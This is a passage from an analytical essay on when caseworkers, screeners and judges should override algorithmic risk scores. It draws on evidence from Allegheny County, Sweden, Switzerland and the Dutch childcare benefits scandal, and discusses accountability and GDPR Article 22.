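A worker will find it hard to be right in more than half of her reversals, because this score is already right in 85% of cases. If she reversed 100 of 1,000 scores at random, she would correct about 15 errors and make about 85 new ones, raising the total from 150 to about 220. To reduce errors, she needs some way to find the cases in which the score is more likely to be wrong than right.

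The formula has limits. With three profiles, a counsellor can move a man from one wrong profile to another, which neither adds nor removes an error. If she gets the profile she wants by ticking a different box, r doesn't include her decision, and the score looks better or worse because of it. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a missed case of abuse is worse than an unnecessary visit. And many scores have no agreed right answer. Saxena and colleagues point out that public services define their outcomes poorly and inconsistently, and a person's situation can stabilise and deteriorate several times. If a family is coping in March and in crisis by July, it is hard to say whether a decision in February to leave them alone was an error.

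### When the scores were miscalculated

Some of the best evidence on overrides comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners at its child-welfare hotline decide whether to "screen in" a report, or send someone to investigate. They have the caller's account and hundreds of items from public records. Since August 2016 they have also had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. It uses two statistical models to estimate the risk that the authorities will remove a child from home and the risk that somebody will report the child again. Screeners see the highest result for any child in the case. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county's human services department describes the score as one part of a holistic assessment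 and says that screeners always keep their discretion (Allegheny County DHS, 2024).

Some time after the launch, the county discovered a fault in the tool's inputs. Database queries were returning zeros, so a family with a history of child-welfare cases could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen, using data on 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017.

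The screeners caught many of the scores that were too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Investigators' later decisions support the screeners' judgment. After a visit, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families in this band whose scores were too low and for 15% of the others.

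Screeners were less good at catching scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. The difference is in the right direction, but most of the wrongly labelled families still got an investigation. Below the highest scores, screeners hardly corrected overestimates.

The study compares screeners' decisions with the tool's own corrected score, so it is good evidence that screeners could make up for a computer fault, but not that they could improve on the tool when it worked. Some corrected scores also reflect facts that changed after the call, such as who the alleged perpetrator was. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the zeros.

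The screeners were well placed to notice errors because they could look up the correct records themselves and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether people who join when a tool is already in use would do as well.

The tool gives no reasons for a score, so screeners have to guess what drives it. These guesses matter because a screener who combines the score with her own information needs to know what the score already includes. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed hotline workers and observed them on the job to study how they handle this.

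Workers can struggle to judge when to depart from a score if they don't know which facts it already reflects. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a case in which a relative had reported a filthy house, parents on cocaine and a one-year-old left unsupervised. The records showed past drug problems. But a visitor had found the house clean, the mother sober for a year and the father employed, although he said he was using drugs again. If the past drug problems have already raised the score, a screener who considers them again counts them twice. If she assumes that the score covers the father's relapse, which may not be in any database yet, she may not count it at all.

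### Overriding a tool that works

Swedish employment caseworkers had a tool that worked as its designers intended but was not very accurate. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 of their decisions from 2022. The tool used 26 inputs to predict whether a jobseeker would find work unaided within six months, then recommended either independent search or a programme such as coaching or training. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The 892 caseworkers could not see the score, only the recommendation, which they departed from in 13.5% of cases.

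Jobseekers booked a time slot and got whichever caseworker was free, so no caseworker had systematically easier clients. The caseworkers can therefore be compared with each other, but comparing them with the algorithm is harder because of what economists call the selective labels problem. If a caseworker sends a woman to coaching, nobody can observe whether she would have found a job without it.

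Rambjer dealt with this by using the differences between caseworkers, some of whom left 71% of their clients to search alone and others 97%. She plotted each caseworker's results against this share and extended the line to 100%, where a hypothetical caseworker would leave everyone to search alone. The employment rate at that point is an estimate of how all the jobseekers would have done unaided. She repeated this for jobseekers above various scores to estimate the results the algorithm would have achieved. The method assumes that the line continues unchanged beyond the data, but the extension is short.

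The people whom caseworkers left to search alone were 1.3 percentage points less likely to find work within six months than an equal share of jobseekers chosen by the algorithm would have been. Caseworkers did 0.5 points better than random selection, and only one in five beat the algorithm. The agency had also weakened its tool by using cut-offs that changed with the length of unemployment. Compared with ranking people by the raw score, these cut-offs lowered the job-finding rate of those selected by another full point, nearly as much as the caseworkers' departures did.

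This comparison assumes that programmes should go to the people least likely to find work, but they may not be the people who benefit most. A man with a serious illness may have poor prospects that interview practice won't improve, while a skilled welder who writes bad applications may gain a lot from a little coaching. Rambjer shows that ranking people by risk also identifies those who would benefit most only if the benefit of a programme falls steadily as a person's prospects improve. Bail is simpler, because detaining the defendant most likely to reoffend also prevents the most crime.

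The Swedish caseworkers could therefore have improved on even a perfect prediction. But total employment didn't rise when they departed from the algorithm. Going from no departures to the average rate reduced full-time employment within six months by 1.4 percentage points and earnings by about 3%. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers may have tried to choose the people who would benefit most and judged this badly. By twelve months the effect on employment was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and some training may take longer than that to help.

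*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025), a study of American bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. The study offers suggestive evidence that they were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm did not have and less likely to overreact to highly salient events.

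The successful minority in Sweden is harder to characterise. These workers had about the same experience and pay as the others, but they departed from the algorithm less often. This fits the arithmetic, since a worker who overrides the algorithm only in the cases she is surest about should have a higher p.

### What a worker can add

Swedish caseworkers had to record a reason when they rejected a recommendation for job search assistance. The table shows what happened to the people they left to search alone. The last column compares their six-month employment rate with the 55.6% Rambjer would expect from random selection.

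| Caseworker's reason | Jobseekers | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Has some work already, or a job starting soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already gets help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 |

The comparison is rough, because most people with this recommendation had been unemployed for at least six months. Still, the largest gain came from a plain fact that the software lacked. A caseworker who hears that a man starts a new job next month can easily tell that he doesn't need coaching. Caseworkers' own impressions of people's chances also helped, but less.

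Some of the other overrides look bad only because they are judged by whether the person found full-time work. Company board members were not eligible for the programme, so a caseworker who rejected the recommendation was applying the rules correctly, even if few of these people found full-time work. Overrides for people who declined are harder to judge. Only about 24% of them found full-time work within six months, so many probably needed help. But the agency told caseworkers to consider jobseekers' preferences, and a caseworker who respects a refusal isn't predicting whether the person will find work.

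A worker can therefore improve on a score if she knows something relevant that the model lacks, or if she pursues a legitimate goal that it does not measure. Saxena and colleagues note that most child welfare algorithms concentrate on risk and leave out a family's strengths and the shortage of services. A screener might reasonably decide against investigating a high-scoring family because a capable grandmother has moved in. That decision would count as an error if screeners were judged only on whether they followed the score.

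A worker can also excuse almost any decision by saying that she was pursuing a goal the model doesn't measure. This explanation is more convincing if she can name the goal beforehand and the agency can check whether her overrides serve it.

### When workers believe the prediction but use it differently

A worker can also accept a prediction and still not do what the agency wanted. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg, where the employment service wanted to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment and help them early. Between October 2013 and February 2014, 86 caseworkers met 3,183 new jobseekers and recorded information about them, such as their motivation. An algorithm then predicted how long each person would be unemployed. After giving their own estimate, caseworkers saw the prediction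 for a random half of their clients.

Caseworkers had no recommended category to override and were free to decide what to do with the number. They used it to revise their estimates, but they gave more attention to people with short predicted unemployment and were more likely to invite them to a second meeting within a month. These jobseekers left unemployment sooner and their later wages were no lower, although they were the people who needed help least.

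In the half of cases without a prediction, caseworkers did not put more effort into people they themselves expected to find work quickly, which suggests that they did not simply prefer easy clients. Arni and Körtner propose that the caseworkers wanted to avoid blame. Without a prediction, a caseworker can attribute a long spell of unemployment to a difficult case. If the algorithm has predicted three months and the client is still unemployed after six, her supervisor may ask what she did wrong. The effect was largest when the caseworker also expected a short spell, which fits this explanation because the target was then within reach. Blame avoidance remains an interpretation, because the experiment did not vary what supervisors could see.

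Explicit recommendations may protect decision-makers from blame, whereas the Fribourg predictions took protection away. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not get a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This fits the idea that recommendations changed how much blame judges risked, since a judge who releases a defendant on the algorithm's advice is partly protected if the defendant reoffends.

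The Fribourg experiment is relevant to calculating whether overrides improve decisions because a caseworker can judge every client more accurately and still spend her time on the wrong ones. Measuring whether workers agree with a prediction would not reveal this.

### Inconsistency and race

Even good discretion has a drawback if people in the same circumstances get different decisions. In Allegheny County, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners consistently sent more cases for investigation than junior and temporary staff did, even when the referrals had the same characteristics and the same displayed score. The senior staff may have been better at spotting danger or more cautious. Either way, whether a family was investigated depended partly on which screener handled the referral.

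Discretion can also let in prejudice, which might happen through selective adherence to scores. But scores can have racial disparities too, so it isn't obvious that workers make them worse. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions of Allegheny's screeners with those the tool would have made alone. The county then sent the researchers corrected data, and *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of rerunning every analysis. The table gives the corrected shares of children screened in, for cases in which screeners had a choice.

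| | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The racial gap in screeners' decisions was almost the same after the tool arrived as before. It was much smaller than in a simulation where the tool decided alone, but the county never used the tool that way. It would therefore be fairer to say that screeners stopped the tool from widening the gap than that they narrowed it. The simulation also screened in every child the tool rated as high-risk, about 59% of the Black and white children, while screeners chose about 47%. Some of the difference between the two gaps may therefore come from how many families the simulation selected for investigation, as well as which ones.

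A smaller gap does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions. In the original analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the screeners were slightly ahead, by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt the measure, because an investigation can itself lead to the removal that the tool is meant to predict, and because screeners don't share the definition of a good decision built into the tool.

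Other results suggest that scores can reduce disparities when workers use them with care. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* cites an estimate that the tool reduced the Black-white gap in removals after an investigation from 4.3% to 1.2%. In their randomised trial at another agency, Grimon and Mills found that access to an algorithm made investigations of low-risk children less racially disproportionate. They suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. The workers there cared about racial equality, so the result may not apply to staff who care less about it.

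The Swedish algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives. Rambjer thinks this gap was wider than the two groups' job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives, narrowing the gap almost entirely by sending more natives to programmes. Their departures from the algorithm reduced natives' employment but had no clear effect on immigrants' employment.

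### How many overrides to allow

If some overrides are valuable and others harmful, an agency might limit their number. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a worker who has a fixed number of overrides to use over a fixed number of periods. In each period, two households compete for one place, such as a room in transitional housing. The default rule gives it to the more vulnerable household, and an override gives it to the one that would benefit more. About half the time these are the same household, so an override would make no difference.

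The best policy is a threshold rule. The worker should override only if today's gain is at least as large as the value of keeping that override for later:

threshold = V(T − 1, K) − V(T − 1, K − 1)

Here V is the total welfare she can expect with a given number of periods and overrides left. Suppose she has one override to use over two days, and an override would gain 10 on half of all days and nothing on the rest. Saving it for tomorrow is worth 5 on average, so she should use it today if it would gain 10.

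Now suppose nine out of ten of these gains are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 91. The average is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but she should pass up the small gains and wait for a large one. Her chance of overriding today falls from 50% to 5%. An agency should therefore expect overrides to be rare where most exceptions make little difference and a few prevent a disaster, and regular where the gains are all similar. If every gain were a hundred times larger, the threshold would also rise a hundredfold and the override rate would stay the same, so a low rate does not mean that little is at stake.

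Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. These data included no official algorithm, so they inferred a default rule from past assignments. Caseworkers made more exceptions to this rule in favour of a type of housing when people moved out and freed places in it. They also made more exceptions on Mondays and early in the financial year. Staffing and intake schedules could explain the timing, but it suggests that a household's chance of an exception may depend on when it arrives.

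The model assumes that the worker can see exactly how much an override would gain, but the Swedish caseworkers and most of the bail judges apparently could not. For workers like them, a tight limit on overrides is useful mainly because it reduces the harm from bad ones. The same limit would also restrict the one judge in ten who beats the algorithm.

An agency could instead let workers with a good record override the score more often, but it would need enough overrides to judge them by. Someone guessing by coin flip would get at least four out of five right 19% of the time, so a record that short is weak evidence of skill. Polish counsellors made only one or two overrides each in the early period, so it would have taken years to tell skill from luck.

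## Who is accountable when a worker follows a score nobody at the desk can explain?

The worker signs every decision, including those in which she accepted the score, however many overrides the agency allows. Suppose the 52-year-old man whom the Polish formula put in profile III asks his counsellor, while the formula is still secret, why he can't take a welding course. She can tell him that people in profile III don't get courses. If he asks why he is in profile III, she can only read out the answers she ticked. Her supervisor can't explain the score either, and the people who could explain it work at a ministry and don't know his case.

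The argument that this arrangement creates an accountability problem of its own has five steps:

1. A person can fully account for a decision only if she can give the reasons for it and could have decided otherwise.
2. The worker could have decided otherwise, because she has the authority to reject the score. But she can't give the reasons for it.
3. The designers can give the reasons for the formula, but they know nothing about the individual case and have no say in it.
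4. Managers decide how long an interview lasts and how welcome an override is, but they choose neither the formula nor the result.
5. The citizen therefore meets a person who is responsible for the decision and can't answer for it.

The demand for reasons helps people dispute how a result was reached. If the man knew that "unable to tell" had added 8 points, he could explain that he has to find somebody to look after his mother before he can start work. Without that knowledge, he can dispute only the result. The demand that the worker could have decided otherwise protects the worker from unfair blame. It would be odd to blame a clerk for reading out a result she has no power to change, even if she knows every reason for it.

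Some kinds of accountability, such as penalties and compensation, don't require anyone who can explain the score. Ministers resign over decisions they never saw, and a court can order a company to pay for damage caused by a machine that nobody understands. But the jobseeker mainly wants an explanation and, if his profile is wrong, a correction. For that, he needs someone who understands both the score and his case.

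The worker's power to decide otherwise may also be weaker than it looks. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues that a person can remain formally responsible without being able to scrutinise the output. Spatola reports that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers were later worse at detecting even obvious errors. The short opinion article gives few details of the experiments. If the finding holds for casework, a counsellor could become less able to spot a bad score the longer she uses the tool, even though she keeps the authority to reject it.

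A counsellor who signs without checking can fairly be held responsible if she had time to check and something to check against, such as half an hour and a copy of the points table. The Polish counsellors had about five minutes and no table, so it is less fair to hold them responsible.

Designers don't always have good reasons to give, either. In Poland, where senior ministry officials made most of the main choices, the reason speaking no foreign language carried a 7-point penalty might simply be that a team had agreed on it. When a model learns its weights from data, its designers can report the weights but may not know why a particular answer predicts the outcome.

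### The same question under four arrangements

The man could ask about his welding course in an office that worked quite differently.

If the counsellor had full discretion, she might tell him she expected him to drop out. He could show her the certificates from the last two courses he finished, and she might change her mind. If she didn't, her superior could ask what she had based her view on.

If a written rule reserved the course for people under 50, she couldn't help him, but she could show him the rule. He could check whether it applied to him and ask a court whether the age limit was lawful.

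If the system were fully automated, he would get a letter refusing the course. He could object, and an official would then look at his case for the first time, as happened in the Dutch student grants office after 1986. The agency could not pretend that anyone had already considered his circumstances.

When the score is opaque and a person makes the decision, the counsellor refuses an applicant the course because of his profile. If he complains, her superior finds that she asked every question, ticked an answer to each and accepted the recommended profile. She followed the procedure, so the complaint seems to have no basis.

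| Arrangement | Who can give the reasons | Who can change the result | Where an appeal goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discretion | The worker | The worker or her superior | To a superior or a court, which can ask the worker why |
| Written rule | The worker can show how it applies, and the rule-makers can defend it | The worker, if she got the facts wrong; otherwise the rule-makers | To a superior or a court, which can compare the facts with the rule |
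| Full automation | The designers and legal staff | The agency, by correcting the data or the software | To an official who looks at the case for the first time |
| Opaque advice with a human decision | The worker for the answers she entered, the designers for the formula | The worker, though she seldom does | To a superior or a court, which sees a human decision but not how the score came about |

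The table describes typical cases, and a particular country may offer less, as Poland did by allowing no appeal against a profile.

Adding a worker to an automated process is a safeguard if she catches errors, as the screeners in Allegheny County did when faulty data made scores too low. But if she almost never changes a result, her signature can make the agency's part in it harder to see than it would be under full automation. People who object to the formula end up complaining about her, though she has done nothing wrong. Green makes a related criticism of policies that rely on human oversight.

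The only advantage of full automation is that the agency has no worker at the desk to blame. That doesn't make it better overall, because the man would have nobody to tell about his mother.

### What Dutch reviewers knew about a flagged file

In the Netherlands, tax officials falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains why the accusations were so ruinous. The state covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for families with high incomes to as much as 96% for those with low ones. It pays in advance and reclaims any excess later. The tax authorities could reclaim everything over a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share. Poorer parents had received more, so they often owed more, and the debt could easily reach tens of thousands of euros.

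From 2013, the benefits office used a risk classification model to help choose which applications an official would check. The best evidence on how the model worked is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report that the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, completed in July 2020. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared new applications with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and gave each new application a risk score from 0 to 1. Every month, officials received the 100 applications with the highest scores to check by hand.

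One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. The director of the benefits office told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk score but was not enough on its own to make it high. The regulator concluded that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that the officials who checked the files could not see which indicators had produced a score. The Tax Administration had confirmed this in writing, stating that the official handling a case "does not know why the system selects a case" (in translation). Amnesty International gives the same account, but it relies on the regulator's report and so is not a separate finding. The regulator's finding is still solid, because the Tax Administration was admitting something that reflected badly on it.

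The reviewing official could still phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to the counter, and payment could stop in the meantime. According to Amnesty International, she could also label a parent a fraudster however minor the error. Like the Polish counsellor, she had authority over the case without knowing the reasons for the score. She was worse off in one respect, because the counsellor had entered most of the answers herself.

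Parents who asked which document was missing, or what information was wrong, often got no answer. The model's opacity was only part of the reason. Officials could not tell parents why the software had selected their files, because they did not know. But they presumably knew which documents they were waiting for and could have named them. Amnesty International writes that the tax authorities consistently refused to clarify their decisions, which is a different failing from being unable to explain them.

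The office could probably have shown its reviewers which indicators had raised a score. Amnesty International calls the model a black box and stresses that it was self-learning, but training the model produced a scorecard that listed the indicators and the value of each. The regulator obtained eight of these scorecards, covering March 2016 to April 2019.

There is a case for not telling reviewers why the software picked a file. An official who learns that the reason was a long journey to the nursery may check only the journey. One who sees "not Dutch" on the list may become more suspicious of the parent. But an official who knows only that the score was high is also suspicious, and she can't disregard a bad reason she doesn't know about.

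Some officials would not have objected to the use of nationality. Amnesty International describes how staff responded to a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality by investigating all 6,047 applicants who had it. These staff didn't need a model to search by nationality, and because they had chosen to do it, an investigator could ask them why. But an official reviewing a parent's high-scoring file could truthfully say that she had never held his nationality against him, even though it might have been part of the reason she was given his file.

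The Dutch government used a version of this defence when it pointed out to Amnesty that the regulator had not established that officials stopped anyone's benefits because of nationality after the model selected them. Amnesty replied that the selection itself was discriminatory. Both statements can be true, so questioning the officials would not have uncovered the problem.

Even the regulator found it hard to get a correct answer. In July 2017 the Tax Administration wrote to the regulator that nationality was not a criterion for selecting applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office conceded that the letter had been incorrect or not entirely complete. The regulator made four written demands for information and inspected the offices twice, neither of which a parent could do.

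It is less clear how much of the harm came from the model. Amnesty International does not attribute all of it to the discrimination it describes, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that has studied Dutch welfare algorithms, also says the extent of the model's role is unclear. If the office kept to 100 files a month, the model selected about 7,000 between 2013 and 2019. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of parents officials accused, which means many of them must have come under suspicion in some other way. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed applications from 2014 and 2018 and, NL Times reports, found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to be selected for checks and other supervisory action, but this figure is not limited to selections made by the model.

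Some of the worst treatment followed from a simple threshold. If officials had labelled a parent a fraudster and she had to repay more than €3,000, they assumed by default that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and she lost the right to repay in instalments. The scandal is therefore strong evidence that officials decided on files without knowing why they had received them, but much weaker evidence that this ignorance ruined the families.

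### Many hands and the nearest human

When many people contribute to a harmful result, each can often blame someone else, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. In the childcare scandal, politicians demanded a tough line on fraud, and the law left little room for individual circumstances. The tax authorities had to recover enough money to cover the cost of their new detection methods, so they had a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Other staff built a model that used nationality, and reviewers decided on the files it selected. Amnesty cites a Dutch article whose title translates as "Tens of thousands of victims, but no perpetrators". A parliamentary inquiry found that the government had acted illegally and that MPs and the press had created a hype, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

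Some workers may contribute to a score without knowing it. The city of Rotterdam used a different model to look for welfare fraud, and Lighthouse Reports found that its inputs included caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as comments on people's physical appearance. A caseworker who commented on a client's appearance may have helped put that client under investigation years later.

Automated scores add two difficulties to the much older problem of many hands. First, they can make individual decisions harder to explain. In most large organisations, each person can explain her own part, and an inquiry can put the parts together. The Dutch regulator did this for the childcare model as a whole. But a parent who wanted to know about her own file needed someone to combine it with the scorecard, and the official who had the file was not allowed or not able to do that. Second, the worker's signature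 makes a decision with many contributors look like the work of one person.

The worker may then take the blame for all of them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a worker to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

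Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The operators had made a serious mistake, but the designers had left out the gauge, the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe that kept clogging, and the regulators had neglected valve maintenance.

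The counsellor is in a similar position, since she also acts on an indirect reading of something she can't see. That doesn't mean she also gets the blame. Elish chose accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they show that it can happen but not how often.

The Dutch scandal mostly does not fit this pattern, because the blame went to ministers rather than to the officials who had handled the files. The trade site Nextens reports that the regulator formally addressed its fine for misusing nationality data to the minister of Finance because the minister was responsible for the data. The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021. By July 2022, the regulator's fines had reached €6.45 million and the state had compensated just over 22,000 parents, according to DutchNews (2022). Before ministers were blamed, though, the blame had fallen for years on the parents, who had even less control over the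 system than the officials did.

The number of victims probably made the difference, because nobody could plausibly blame one official for tens of thousands of accusations. A single disaster is more likely to produce the result Elish describes. If a child dies after a hotline screener drops a low-scoring report, reporters can find the screener's name more easily than the names of the people who built the model.

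In Poland, following the score protected counsellors, who feared blame mainly for overriding it. This is almost the reverse of a crumple zone, but it may be no better for the jobseeker. A mistake that a worker can blame on the software may never come up, whereas blaming her for it, even unfairly, at least means somebody has recognised it.

### Is the problem any different from familiar ones?

On one view, a score is just a complicated rule, and officials have always applied rules that other people wrote. A benefits officer usually can't explain why parliament set an income limit where it did, and we don't think this makes her unaccountable.

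But a citizen can read a published rule, check whether it applies to him and ask a court to interpret it. When the designers of the Dutch grants system misread the rules on travel expenses, an administrative court could reject their version because it could compare that version with the statute. This distinguishes a published rule from a secret formula, but much less from a points table that anybody can look up. After the Polish table became public, a counsellor could have added up the man's 61 points in front of him and shown him which answers put him over the cut-off. She still could not have justified giving 8 points for "unable to tell", but she would have been in no worse a position than the benefits officer with the income limit.

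Hiding the recorded answers from jobseekers and denying them an appeal were serious faults, but an agency could do both just as easily with a paper form. So the objection largely succeeds for a simple score that the agency has published in full.

Publishing a model that nobody can follow by hand allows an expert to test it, but does not give welfare recipients a rule they can read and apply to themselves. Lighthouse Reports obtained the Rotterdam model, which used 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people by a series of up to nine questions and corrected for the errors of the previous trees.

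A clear rule can also be unfair. An official could have explained the €3,000 threshold in a sentence, and the families would have been just as badly off. But anyone who heard the explanation could have seen that a debt of €3,000 doesn't show whether a parent meant to cheat, especially when the debt may stem from a missing signature.

Few doctors could explain the chemistry of every blood test they order, but patients do not usually conclude that nobody is accountable for the diagnosis.

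A doctor, however, can find out how often the test is wrong, because researchers have compared its results with confirmed diagnoses. If the result doesn't fit the patient, she can order a different test. She has a reason to rely on the result even though she can't explain how the laboratory arrived at it. Polish counsellors had no error rate to give them a reason to rely on the score.

Rotterdam did evaluate its model. According to internal documents obtained by Lighthouse Reports, it was only 50% better than random selection at predicting fraud, which included unintentional mistakes. Suppose, for example, that 10 out of every 100 recipients chosen at random had broken the rules. Among 100 chosen by the model, about 15 would have broken them, and the city would be investigating 85 people who had not. An official who knew these figures could truthfully explain to someone why the city was investigating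 him, but the explanation would be weak.

The reply therefore succeeds against scores that nobody has tested or that have done badly in tests, but it has less force against an accurate score with a known error rate. If a counsellor could tell a jobseeker that the tool was right about nine people in ten, and had some other way to check whether it was wrong about him, she would be in much the same position as the doctor and would not need to understand the formula.

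A jobseeker still has more reason than a patient to want to see how a result came about. A blood test shows the patient's condition, and doctor and patient then discuss what to do about it, whereas the Polish profile determined both how employable a jobseeker supposedly was and what help he could get. Doctor and patient also normally want the same thing, while an employment office short of money has an interest in finding some people ineligible for a course.

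Like the score, a counsellor's thinking can't be inspected directly, and the reasons she gives may not be the real ones. Pilots in the flight simulator sincerely remembered warning signs that had never appeared. If a counsellor refuses a man a course because she dislikes him, she will probably say that he lacks motivation, and she may believe it.

The usual answer is that one can question a person. The head of department in the Dutch grants office thought that a student with a car could pay for his own education. Once the department head gave that reason, the student could reply that he had borrowed the car from his brother, and a superior could ask whether the department head treated every student with a car the same way. An official who states a reason has to expect others to check it against the facts and hold her to it in the next case. These checks are useful even if the stated reason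 was not her real one.

Questioning only helps if people know there is something to ask about. It would not have helped the Danish clients whose caseworkers privately thought of them as "heavy", because they never found out. It also takes time, and an overloaded office may answer a complaint with a standard letter whether or not a computer was involved. Human decisions can be easier to challenge than an unexplained score, but in many offices the difference may be small.

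Software is easier to examine than a caseworker in one respect, because testers can give it the same file twice with one detail changed, and a caseworker would recognise the second file. Lighthouse Reports used this method to find out whether gender affected people's risk scores in Rotterdam. The journalists made two copies of the city's data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, left all the other details alone, and ran both copies through the model.

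Unlike the human mind, which is opaque to everyone, the Rotterdam model was opaque mainly to people who lacked its file or did not know how to run it. The journalists needed almost two years to get the material, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam gave them this much access. A woman who wanted to know whether her gender had counted against her could not run the same test, and the official who opened her case file probably couldn't either.

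## What does the law require of the person at the desk?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires very little of the official who uses a score. Its duties fall on the agency that employs her, and her part in the decision matters mainly because it determines which of those duties apply. For example, whether she really took part in the decision largely determines whether the person scored has a right to know how the software reached the result.

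### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This includes decisions based on "profiling", which in the GDPR means any automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Although the article is worded as a right, it works as a prohibition, so an agency can break it even if nobody complains. Lawyers disagreed about this until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled it in 2023 (Mike, 2026, *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*).

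There are three exceptions. An agency may automate a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. An employment office would normally need such a law. Consent would not have worked in Poland, for example, where anyone who refused profiling lost their unemployed status.

Because the law covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an agency could try to avoid it by having an employee click "accept" and saying that a human had decided. The EU's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2017. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that the guidelines require the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider other information besides the score. If staff routinely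 apply a profile without any real influence on the result, the decision still counts as automated.

Levitina points out that an agency has a reason to exaggerate the human's role in a decision. If the decision falls outside Article 22, the agency can argue that it doesn't have to tell people about the automation, and people who don't know about a score are unlikely to complain about it.

### When the score is itself the decision

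The Court's 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It described its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret, and it argued that the lender had made the decision.

The Court rejected that argument in its judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it seriously affects the person. The Court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The calculation was automated, and it seriously affected the person because a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost every case. Calculating the score is therefore itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), Austria's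 highest administrative court, quoted this reasoning at length two weeks after the judgment.

The lender's final say made no difference to the ruling. *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, a note on the ruling, describes how lenders consider other factors but usually refuse credit when the score is low.

The Court was worried about a gap like the one between counsellors and designers. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA. She could not get one from the lender either, because lenders generally don't know how the score works. The Court therefore treated SCHUFA, which could explain the score, as the one making the decision.

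The ruling didn't define "strongly". Refusal in almost every case clearly qualifies, but Swedish employment caseworkers departed from their tool's recommendation in 13.5% of cases, and a court could rule either way on that. The court would also need to know how often the caseworkers would have made the same choice without the tool, which an override rate doesn't show.

### What an explanation has to contain

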